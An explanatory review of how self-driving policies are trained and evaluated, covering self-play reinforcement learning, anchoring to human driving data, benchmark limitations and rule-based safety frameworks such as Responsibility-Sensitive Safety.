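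Even a sensible-looking reward can have odd effects. Discounting reduces the value of delayed rewards, which discourages waiting, so the researchers capped red lights at ten seconds. Suppose that rewards worth 4, the maximum for one trip's goals, lie just beyond a red light. With GIGAFLOW's settings, a ten-second wait reduces their present value by about 0.13. A two-minute wait would reduce it by 1.3, more than the largest penalty for running the light.

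The policy beat the best earlier systems on three public benchmarks without training on any of them. On the one that uses scenes recorded by Waymo, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a behaviour-cloned policy. The researchers reviewed all 187 of its collisions there and judged that it could have avoided only five. In a separate test it drove more than 3 million kilometres on average between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable because every other car in that test was a copy of the policy, set to drive safely.

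Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also measured human-likeness with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recordings. GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, against 0.66 for the best model listed and 0.72 for the recorded driving itself. A policy that never moved scored 0.50 because it had so few collisions. GIGAFLOW avoided collisions well but did not match human driving speeds, scoring 0.26 on the speed component against 0.43 for the best model.

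Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had far less practice, and they scored 17 to 30 out of 100 on benchmarks where GIGAFLOW scored 92 to 99. Some failures came from the reward, which penalised crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, in which a policy collects the reward without doing what its designers wanted, and it accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training reward.

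### DriveZero

Xiaomi's system splits the problem in two. A "teacher" policy first learns to drive in simulation, where it receives the exact positions of everything around it. A second network, which has only cameras, then learns to reproduce the teacher's driving. Running reinforcement learning directly on realistic camera images would be very slow. (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a different way round this and trains on simple drawn images, which a computer can produce quickly.)

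The teacher starts with random parameters and learns by PPO. Its worlds begin from 922,703 recorded scenes, and its goals are places the human driver later reached, but it gets no reward for following the human's path. Training ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 graphics processors and took about 21 hours. The reward at step t is:

rₜ = hₜ + (1 − dₜ) × (gₜ + (1/110) × q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆)

The first term, hₜ, contains the hard penalties, which are −1 for a new collision and a base of −2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road. When one of these events ends the run, dₜ becomes 1 and cancels everything in the brackets. The goal bonus, gₜ, adds 0.5 once, when the car first comes within 1.5 metres of its goal. Each q is a soft score between 0 and 1. The six scores cover crossing lane lines, keeping to the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A run lasts 110 steps,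 or 22 seconds, so the soft scores add a total of 1 to the reward if the driving is faultless.

Multiplying the scores stops the policy from making up for one bad habit with several good ones. If five scores are 1 and the sixth is 0.2, the product is 0.2, while the average is 0.87.

This reward doesn't cover red lights. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's researchers added a reward for obeying them, and the share of scenes in which the policy ran a light that the human driver had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. But the policy's scores on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving, fell in all six test settings. nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, so the policy's greater caution at lights lowered its scores without earning any credit.

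In the final stage, the camera-only network learns to imitate the teacher, which is also a network. This method is called distillation. For each recorded scene, the teacher drives a short path and the camera-only network proposes 64. Training adjusts only the proposal closest to the teacher's path, so the others can still represent different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to score the proposals, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

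The teacher improved the network's score by supplying more paths per scene, not because its paths were better training material than human ones. In a controlled comparison, the network scored 93.9 when it learned from human paths and 93.6 when it learned from the teacher's. It reached 94.4 only when the researchers also had the teacher drive to other destinations from the same starting point. A recording can't supply these extra paths, because the human driver took only one route.

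### What 95.3 against 94.8 measures

DriveZero's best-known result comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths through recorded scenes. When trained with extra simulated scenes, DriveZero scored 95.3, while the human drivers' paths scored 94.8. Without those scenes, it matched the human score.

| | Human driver | DriveZero |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
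| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Overall | 94.8 | 95.3 |

DriveZero's higher score came entirely from progress, and it did slightly worse on every safety measure. Xiaomi's researchers show scenes in which the road ahead was clear and DriveZero drove on, but the human hesitated or stayed still. Some of those drivers were probably just slow, but others may have been letting someone go first, which the score would count as lost progress.

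NAVSIM uses log replay, which favours the human driver because the recorded traffic had already adjusted to that person's driving. It also hides much of how drivers affect one another. If DriveZero takes a space that another driver was about to use, the score registers only a collision or a close approach when their paths conflict. It can't show that the other driver had to brake, felt confused or gave up waiting. The result shows that a policy can plan efficient and mostly safe paths without copying human ones, but measuring human compatibility requires a different test.

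### Two cars and one gap

The main objection to self-play is that a policy can learn to cooperate perfectly with copies of itself and still fail to cooperate with people, as a small game shows.

Two cars meet on a sloping street where parked vehicles leave room for only one. Each driver either goes or waits. Going first is worth 1, and waiting while the other passes is worth 0.6, because of the delay. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −10. One driver's payoffs are:

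| | Other driver goes | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −10 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose everyone lets the uphill car go first. A driver who is uphill half the time averages (1 + 0.6)/2, or 0.8. The average is also 0.8 if everyone lets the downhill car go first, or if the first car to arrive goes first, so the reward gives no reason to prefer any of these conventions.

Self-play settles on one of these conventions largely by chance, and training then reinforces it. Among copies that follow "uphill first", an uphill car that waits gets a reward of 0 instead of 1, and a downhill car that goes gets −10 instead of 0.6. Because both departures from the convention lose reward, PPO makes them rarer.

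On a street where people follow "downhill first", this car and the other driver both go when the car is uphill, and each gets −10. When the car is downhill, both wait, and each gets 0. The car's average reward falls from 0.8 to −5. If people follow "first to arrive" instead, the car's convention matches theirs about half the time. The four equally likely cases give the car 1, −10, 0 and 0.6, for an average of −2.1.

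Real drivers can brake when they see a car coming, so most clashes would end in a near miss. If two hard stops score −1 each instead of −10, the average against "downhill first" is −0.5. This is still much worse than 0.8, and the problem would not show up in the car's training record.

In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a strong strategy holds up against any opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes have come in such games, while drivers can gain or lose together.

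Experiments have found signs of the same problem in simulated traffic. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But the main-road car gave way in 59% of the meetings, although the side-road car was supposed to. Hiding the line changed the outcome in only one meeting. The policy had found its own way of deciding who went first, which a person on the main road would not expect. The reward included nothing about giving way, so the experiment shows what self-play produces when nobody specifies the rule.

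Cornelisse and colleagues tested a policy trained purely by self-play with their simple reward. It collided in 1.0% of runs among copies of itself and in 2.7% among replayed human drivers. Replayed drivers can't brake, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers judged the policy at fault in 2.1% of runs.

### Better rewards and more varied partners

Supporters of self-play can reply that the fault lies in the training set-up. If people let the uphill car go first, engineers can penalise a downhill car for going first. With a penalty of 2, a downhill car that goes first gets a reward of −1 even when the other driver waits, while one that waits gets 0. "Downhill first" is then no longer stable, and self-play should settle on the human convention.

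They can also vary the partners. Suppose half the cars in training follow "uphill first" and half follow "downhill first", and the policy cannot tell which is which. The expected reward is (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 for going and (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3 for waiting, so the policy learns to wait every time. This is safe, but the average reward is much less than 0.8, and half the meetings end in a standoff.

A policy does better when it can respond to the other car's first movement. GIGAFLOW trained this kind of response by hiding each driver's goals and weights. In one test, its policy turned left across traffic when the oncoming car gave way and waited when it did not. This is the strongest answer to the objection, because the car no longer has to know the local convention in advance. However, it still depends on the other driver showing what they are about to do. In the Tartu experiments, the policy and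 an oncoming car sometimes both braked, and then neither moved again.

This reply requires a great deal of engineering. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms, plus several kinds of randomisation, and consider the approach laborious and brittle. Each new term needs a definition that a computer can check. Sisask and colleagues have yet to find a general way to determine whether a car gave way at a line. Informal local customs are even harder to define. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a 2026 study, adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map, but a map doesn't show how small a gap local drivers will accept.

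A separate safety check solves only part of this problem, because it can reject a dangerous path but can't determine whose turn it is to go. Plus (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, says that it trains through self-play and then screens each candidate path for collisions before the truck follows it. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which maximise reward may still behave unpredictably around people. To address this, it pulls self-play towards human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues do.

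### Who drives the other cars

A policy trained by reward adapts to the traffic in its simulator, so the choice of simulated drivers affects both what the policy learns and how well it appears to drive.

A policy trained only with log replay can't learn that edging forward may persuade someone to make room, because replayed traffic never reacts to the policy's moves.

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula for following the car in front:

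acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap ahead, s* the gap the driver wants, and a the maximum acceleration. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its driver would like to do 15. Xiaomi's settings, a minimum gap of 1 metre plus 1.5 seconds of travel, give a desired gap of 16 metres when the car ahead moves at the same speed. If a is 1 metre per second squared and the gap is 20 metres, the car accelerates slightly, at 0.16 metres per second squared. If the gap is 10 metres, it brakes at about 1.8 metres per second squared.

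IDM cars therefore respond when someone pulls in ahead of them, but the formula does not cover offering, refusing or misjudging a gap. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that such rules capture broad traffic patterns but do not reproduce well how much individual drivers vary. The rules can also produce strange behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed more than half of GIGAFLOW's collisions in the Waymo scenes on IDM cars, some of which swerved into the car GIGAFLOW was driving.

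Learned agents are policies trained to drive the surrounding vehicles. Those trained on recordings can react and reproduce human habits, though they may drift into unrealistic behaviour when the automated car does something the recordings don't contain. Self-play agents improve along with the policy, so the traffic gets harder to handle without anyone designing new scenes, as *TerraZero* (2026) explains. They also share the policy's conventions, which causes the two-car problem. Researchers are adding more variety, as in *SHRED* (2026), where cars, pedestrians and cyclists learn together but have their own rewards and ways of moving. GIGAFLOW's pedestrians, by contrast, moved like very small cars.

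More human-like traffic can expose faults in an automated car that uniform traffic does not. In *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wu and colleagues distorted what simulated drivers perceived to give them styles such as aggressive, tired, drunk or distracted. An aggressive driver, for example, saw the car ahead as further away than it was and so followed too closely. Thirty of these simulated drivers surrounded the automated car under test.

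Li and colleagues report that this traffic exposed up to 68% more failures than ordinary simulated traffic. The figure seems to come from the worst case, in which one planner's driving score fell by 67.6% when all thirty drivers were aggressive. But a fall in score doesn't measure the number of failures, and few real streets contain only aggressive drivers. With a mixture of three driving styles, the scores of six planners fell by 22% to 37% compared with the same routes in calmer traffic, which is still a large drop.

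Xiaomi's results show how a benchmark can hide the value of training in realistic traffic. When its researchers let the teacher policy also drive up to ten of the surrounding vehicles during training, its average nuPlan score barely changed, from 93.0 to 93.1. They attribute this to the benchmark, where IDM drives the other cars, so skill at handling more natural traffic doesn't raise the score. The company still used self-play to train the policy for the small fleet it has tried in real traffic, because replayed and rule-based cars don't respond as real drivers do. It has published a video of the policy driving on a crowded city road, but no figures on collisions or on how often a person had to take over.

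## The case for anchoring self-taught driving to human data

When two cars met on the narrow street, "uphill first" and "downhill first" earned the same average reward of 0.8. A car can therefore learn from reward that it needs some convention, but not which one local people use. A few recordings of local drivers could show which one it is.

Some researchers therefore have the car learn by trial and reward to reach its destination without crashing, and use human data only to steer it towards the conventions people already follow. If they are right, a car should need very little human data, because choosing between several good ways of driving takes much less information than learning to drive.

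The penalty for departing from human behaviour can also be small. Suppose people on this street let the downhill car go first, and training takes 0.05 off the average reward of a policy that does the opposite. That lowers the value of "uphill first" from 0.8 to 0.75, while "downhill first" is still worth 0.8. The penalty has to apply from the start of training, before the policy has settled habits. Once every copy of the policy follows "uphill first", a car that breaks the habit loses far more than 0.05, so the penalty is too small to change it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) credits Lerer and Peysakhovich with an early version of this idea. They found that adding some recorded examples to self-play widens the range of starting points from which training reaches the existing convention.

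### From board games to driving

Researchers first tested this kind of training with people in games. In Diplomacy, seven players need each other's help although only one can win, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer each other's intentions from their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained a program called Diplodocus by self-play while pulling it towards a model of human play. They then ran 200 games with 62 people, with six people and one program in each game. Nobody knew which player was the program.

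Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points. DORA, a program that had learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13%, slightly less than an equal one-seventh share. The results were too uncertain to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but the gap between it and DORA was clear. Starting from human data was not enough, because a program that began as an imitator and then trained without the pull towards human play drifted away from it.

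Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used a similar method for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Their program did better than expert players when each partnered for the first time with a varied group of people.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, applied the method to driving. With 30 minutes of human data, their policy collided with replayed human drivers in 14.65% of test runs, compared with 27.3% for self-play alone. Both rates were very high, partly because the simulator was slow and the policies were trained on only 200 scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a faster simulator and about 140 times as much training.

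### An anchor and a penalty

The 2026 method has two stages. In the first, the researchers took 200 nine-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset, 30 minutes in all, and kept only the path of the Waymo car, which an expert drove by hand. They trained an anchor policy on these paths by behaviour cloning and then froze it. The anchor drives badly, and in replayed traffic it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

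In the second stage, a new policy starts from random behaviour and learns by PPO and self-play, with a simple reward for arriving safely. In every situation the policy reaches, the program also compares its action probabilities with the anchor's and adds a penalty for the difference:

loss = PPO loss + λ × D(anchor ‖ policy)

D(anchor ‖ policy) = Σₐ τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

Here τ(a) is the probability the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the policy's probability for the same action, and λ sets the strength of the pull. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the policy rarely takes actions that the anchor often takes.

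Suppose a car can either yield or go at a junction, and the anchor yields with probability 0.9. For a policy that yields with probability 0.2, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats.

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) For a policy that yields with probability 0.8, the same sum gives 0.106 − 0.069, or about 0.04 nats. Cornelisse and colleagues set λ to 0.075, so the two policies add about 0.086 and 0.003 to the loss, respectively. Training therefore strongly penalizes a policy that tends to do the opposite of what humans do, but barely penalizes one that differs slightly, so the reward can still correct the anchor's many mistakes.

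The penalty is calculated in every situation the policy reaches, including those the recordings don't contain. In those situations, the anchor is extrapolating from half an hour of driving, so its probabilities may be a poor guide to what people would do.

Training ran for 20 billion simulated steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

### What 30 minutes of data changed

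Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes held out of training. The policy controlled the Waymo car while the other traffic followed its recorded paths. They also tested the imitation model SMART for comparison. Its strongest version was trained on the full Waymo training set, which contains 52 days of driving, and then fine-tuned in closed loop.

A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

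| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

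With 30 minutes of data, the at-fault collision rate fell by two-thirds, to less than half of SMART's. More data made little difference. The remaining at-fault collisions were also less violent. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour (24 km/h), where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

Anchoring barely changed the share of scenes that the policy completed safely, from 96.7% to 96.8%, because the anchored policy left the road more than twice as often. The recordings may explain part of this increase. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own paths, the simulator counted 0.8% of them as leaving the road, so a policy that copied them faithfully would reproduce some errors. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already seen departures from the road increase as they strengthened the pull toward human driving.

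With ten minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell but total collisions rose. Collisions where the policy was not at fault (total minus at-fault) rose from 0.6% to 2.5%, and were still at 1.3% with 30 minutes of data. Slower driving is a likely cause. Anchored policies took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for policies trained by self-play alone, and replayed cars run into the back of a slower car because they don't brake for it. Most real drivers would brake, but the test doesn't measure how many would do so in time.

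The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. Road layouts, starting positions and destinations came from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of traffic. When the researchers used only ten scenes, the at-fault rate was 14% even with the anchor. The method therefore needs many recorded scenes, although it needs few demonstrations of human driving.

### Did the policy learn conventions or just slow down?

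Self-play alone produced very fast driving because of discounting. Measured along the route, its cars were on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment. The anchor reduced this distance to 5.6 metres and the average sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. The researchers judged from videos that anchored cars left longer gaps, avoided cutting in and yielded at junctions.

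If the improvement came from yielding at the right junctions, it would support the idea that human data selects a convention, but longer gaps and lower speeds would prevent collisions under almost any convention. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the policy trained by self-play alone had no penalty for speeding or following too closely. Adding a simple penalty might have achieved part of the improvement without human data. The policies also received no information about traffic lights or signs, which often determine who goes first.

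Anchoring also made the driving more human-like, raising the score on Waymo's realism benchmark from 0.680 for self-play alone to 0.725. But higher realism did not always mean fewer collisions. SMART had the highest realism score, at 0.755, yet collided more often than the anchored policy.

The advantage over SMART also depended on the scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues picked out the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed those of other road users most often, where conventions should matter most. In these scenes, the at-fault rate was 4.9% for self-play alone, 2.6% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data and 2.7% for SMART. The lead over SMART had almost disappeared, although the researchers write that their lead held by the same margins.

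### A larger anchor

*SPACeR*, by researchers at the simulation company Applied Intuition and three universities, uses a much stronger anchor, a SMART-type model trained on Waymo's large dataset and then fine-tuned in closed loop. The anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the policy receives only what is near its own car. The policy is about fifty times smaller than the anchor and runs about ten times faster, which makes it useful for filling a simulator with traffic.

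The researchers also calculated the divergence in the reverse direction, D(policy ‖ anchor). If the policy yields 99.9% of the time at the junction where the anchor yields 90% of the time, the penalty used by Cornelisse and colleagues is 0.37 nats and the reversed one is only 0.10. If the anchor goes once in a thousand times but the policy goes once in five, the original penalty is 0.22 nats and the reversed one is 0.88. The reversed penalty is therefore small when the policy drops one of the things people do, and large when it adds something they almost never do. A car trained with it may behave less variedly than human drivers but should seldom do anything bizarre.

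SPACeR raised the realism score from 0.710 for self-play alone to 0.741. The fine-tuned imitation model scored 0.766. SPACeR also rewarded actions to which the anchor gave a high probability, but this reward did little by itself, and nearly all the improvement came from the divergence.

A better anchor helped less than one might expect. When SPACeR used a small reference model that scored only 0.636, the resulting policy still reached 0.732. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their realism score stopped rising after 30 minutes of data and suspected that the anchor was too weak. SPACeR's results make that explanation less likely, although the two systems differ in many other ways. The results fit better with the idea that the policy needs only rough guidance from human data.

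The realism benchmark has its own faults. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park, while SPACeR's car continued along the road without touching the kerb. SPACeR's car received a low score because the benchmark scores cars on how closely they match what the recorded driver did.

### Adding imitation to practice in rebuilt streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used both reward and human data to train a policy that drives from camera images. They rebuilt 4,305 recordings of dense, risky traffic using Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can draw it from positions the camera never occupied. The policy could therefore leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images.

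It first learned by imitation from 2,000 hours of expert driving. Training then alternated between reinforcement learning in 3,968 of the rebuilt scenes and further imitation. On the other 337 scenes, the researchers measured the collision ratio for different mixtures:

| Reinforcement steps for each imitation step | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.089 |
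| 8 | 0.125 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 |

The best mixture beat both extremes, so human data did more than make the driving look natural. But RAD uses human data for much more than anchoring, since the policy first learned to drive from 2,000 hours of it. Even the "reinforcement only" version started from this training, and its reward penalised straying too far from the expert's path. The experiment supports using both methods, but it offers little evidence on whether human data is needed only for conventions. The other road users in RAD also replayed recorded movements and so did not react to the car, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

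### Why log replay favours an anchored car

The claim that anchored cars suit human drivers rests mostly on log replay, which favours any policy that drives like the person it replaces. Suppose an oncoming driver saw the Waymo car hanging back and turned across its path. In the replay, she turns at the same moment whatever the policy does. If a new policy gets the car there two seconds earlier, it hits her, although in real life she would have seen it coming and waited. A policy that keeps the original driver's pace avoids the collision because the car arrives after she has gone.

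The anchor learned from people driving the same fleet of Waymo cars, so it pulls the policy towards the speed and position that the replayed traffic leaves room for. Some of the fall from 2.1% to 0.7% may therefore come from driving more like those people rather than from interacting better with others.

Another result from Cornelisse and colleagues shows how far a replay score can mislead. The policies they trained directly against replayed traffic had the best at-fault rates in the replay test, at 0.2% to 0.3%. When copies of the same policy drove all the cars, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

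In the 200 hard scenes, the researchers also tried traffic that reacts, using cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The at-fault rate was 3.8% for self-play alone, 2.8% with 30 minutes of human data and 3.6% with three hours, each with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Anchoring still seems to help, but less consistently than it did against replayed people. IDM cars follow a formula, so this result is no better as evidence about human drivers, but it does suggest that the size of the benefit depends on what controls the other cars.

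*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem is real. The researchers tested policies in eight kinds of traffic, including cautious, aggressive and replayed drivers. A policy trained by self-play alone almost never caused a collision among cars driven by policies like itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars. Training for 100 billion steps did not close the gap. However, the researchers did not test an anchored policy. They improved results by handing control to the learned policy only when a rule-based planner found no acceptable path, so human data may be one of several remedies.

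### A trial with living drivers

Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that only driving on real roads can fully test compatibility with people. As an intermediate step, they suggest having people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. The Diplomacy tournament is a good model for such a trial. Participants would meet another car at merges, narrow streets and turns across traffic without knowing whether a person or a program was driving it.

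The trial would need to compare an anchored policy with self-play alone, an imitation model and other people. It should also include a self-play policy with a simple penalty for speeding and following too closely, to test whether the human data has any benefit beyond that of slower driving.

Counting collisions would not be enough. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a well-trained self-play policy fails mostly by running out of time, because it keeps yielding or gets stuck in a standoff. Researchers should therefore also record how long each encounter takes, how often the person has to brake hard and whether the person correctly predicted who would go first.

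The most informative version of the test would use two cities with different driving customs and train one policy with an anchor from each. Each anchor would need only half an hour of human driving data. Each policy would then drive with people from both cities. If the human data determines which convention a policy learns, each policy should do better with drivers from the city its data came from. If a policy does equally well with both groups, it has probably learned little more from its anchor than to slow down and keep its distance.

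## The case for written rules and stated values

Pulling a policy towards human driving makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't rule it out. The best such policy that Cornelisse and colleagues trained with human data still caused a collision in 0.6% of test runs. Nobody could trace those collisions to a line of code. Some engineers therefore want to write down certain duties, such as keeping a safe distance or stopping for a school bus, and check every planned path against them.

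### What mileage can't prove

Developers usually argue that a car is safe by driving it a long way and counting crashes. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver assistance technology, called this "naive at best" for very rare events. They put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours and guessed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even then, a car that causes an average of one fatal crash per billion hours would have about a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. Strictly speaking, a change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

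They didn't expect simulation to fill the gap. A simulator may accurately predict one policy's crash rate but fail on the next, because the new policy does something odd that confuses human drivers and nobody has modelled their confusion.

The thousandfold target is open to dispute. If people only want automated cars to be safer than human drivers, large fleets can gather useful evidence much sooner, especially on nonfatal crashes. But crash totals describe average performance, so a fleet could have an excellent injury record and still violate a duty that applies every time, such as not driving past a stopped school bus.

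### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety or RSS, turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. The duty of care requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others. No car can promise to stay out of every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never causes one. It starts from five rules:

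- Don't run into the vehicle in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, and don't force it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first of these becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still speeding up during that moment. It then brakes, perhaps only moderately. The gap has to be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

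d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and afterwards brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max. (If the answer is negative, the minimum distance is zero.)

Two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond when the front car brakes, and may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time. It covers 10 metres before it responds, plus 0.25 metres if it accelerates at the full rate. It is then travelling at 21 metres per second and, braking at 4 metres per second squared, needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 metres per second squared, stops in 25 metres. The minimum safe gap is therefore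 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which the rear car covers in about two seconds at its initial speed.

The cars can't collide while the gap is longer than d. When it shrinks to d, the rear car has the response time to react, then must brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that the front car may do in that time, so the cars don't touch. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to d, so the guarantee continues to hold. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the limit each one places on the car's acceleration and applies the strictest.

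RSS has similar definitions for sideways distance, oncoming cars and junctions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all cars on a multi-lane road respond properly, none of them collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later confirmed the rule for following another car with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and carried the result over to working code. No amount of training data provides this kind of assurance. The proofs assume that the sensors have measured distances and speeds correctly, a problem that Mobileye treats separately.

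### Two seconds in real traffic

Britain's Highway Code recommends a two-second gap on fast roads, so the distance in the worked case would not be unusual for a careful driver, though many people leave less. A busy motorway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a 4.5-metre car takes about 0.2 seconds of that to pass, which leaves an average gap of 1.6 seconds. If every car kept the RSS distance, the lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour.

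The answer depends heavily on the settings, however. Changing one at a time gives these distances:

| Setting changed | Minimum gap at 20 m/s | In seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6, not 4 | 22.0 m | 1.1 |
| Front car brakes by at most 6, not 8 | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| Response time of 1 second, not 0.5 | 56.5 m | 2.8 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

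Choosing these numbers involves value judgments. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds and the rear car may hit it. Setting b_max at 6 instead of 8 lets traffic flow more freely but exposes more people to that crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to choose the values. They also expect automated cars to be able to keep shorter gaps, because these cars usually respond faster and brake more effectively than people.

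Merging is harder. Where the lane ends and traffic moves at 30 km/h, the original settings give a minimum gap of 11 metres. Drivers there are about 12 metres apart, so they already comply. But a 4.5-metre car joining them needs a gap of more than 26 metres, to leave 11 in front and 11 behind. It can signal and edge towards the line, but it can't move in until someone drops well back. If the driver behind is human, the car needs even more room, because people take longer than half a second to react.

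To avoid this kind of paralysis, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter reading of the law, under which a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. That rule would block traffic in most societies. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and adds that society decides the boundary between the two. Where local drivers accept 4-metre gaps at a merge, the published formula and local custom differ widely on where that boundary lies.

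The formula also leaves some conventions open. If two cars meet on a street with room for one, RSS makes both of them brake. They won't crash, but somebody still has to program the car to follow the local custom on whether the uphill driver goes first.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A car may have to cross a solid line to get round a broken-down lorry. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out a method for such conflicts, which they used on cars at nuTonomy, a self-driving company then owned by the supplier Aptiv. They treat a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above it, multiplied by the largest excess. Four seconds at 50 km/h would score 20. If the car has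 to speed to avoid something worse, the scoring still favours speeding as little as possible.

A rulebook ranks these rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, so greater comfort cannot make up for a worse safety score. The ranking can also be partial, which leaves manufacturers free to decide the rest of the order.

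Censi and colleagues tested this with a stationary vehicle that partly blocked the lane. When clearance from obstacles ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane line to leave more room. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle.

In another of their tests, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, it could not stop in time. When every collision counted the same, the planner swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding blame ranked higher, it stayed in lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Under that ranking, the car has a harder impact to avoid being at fault,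 which many people would find hard to defend if they saw it written down.

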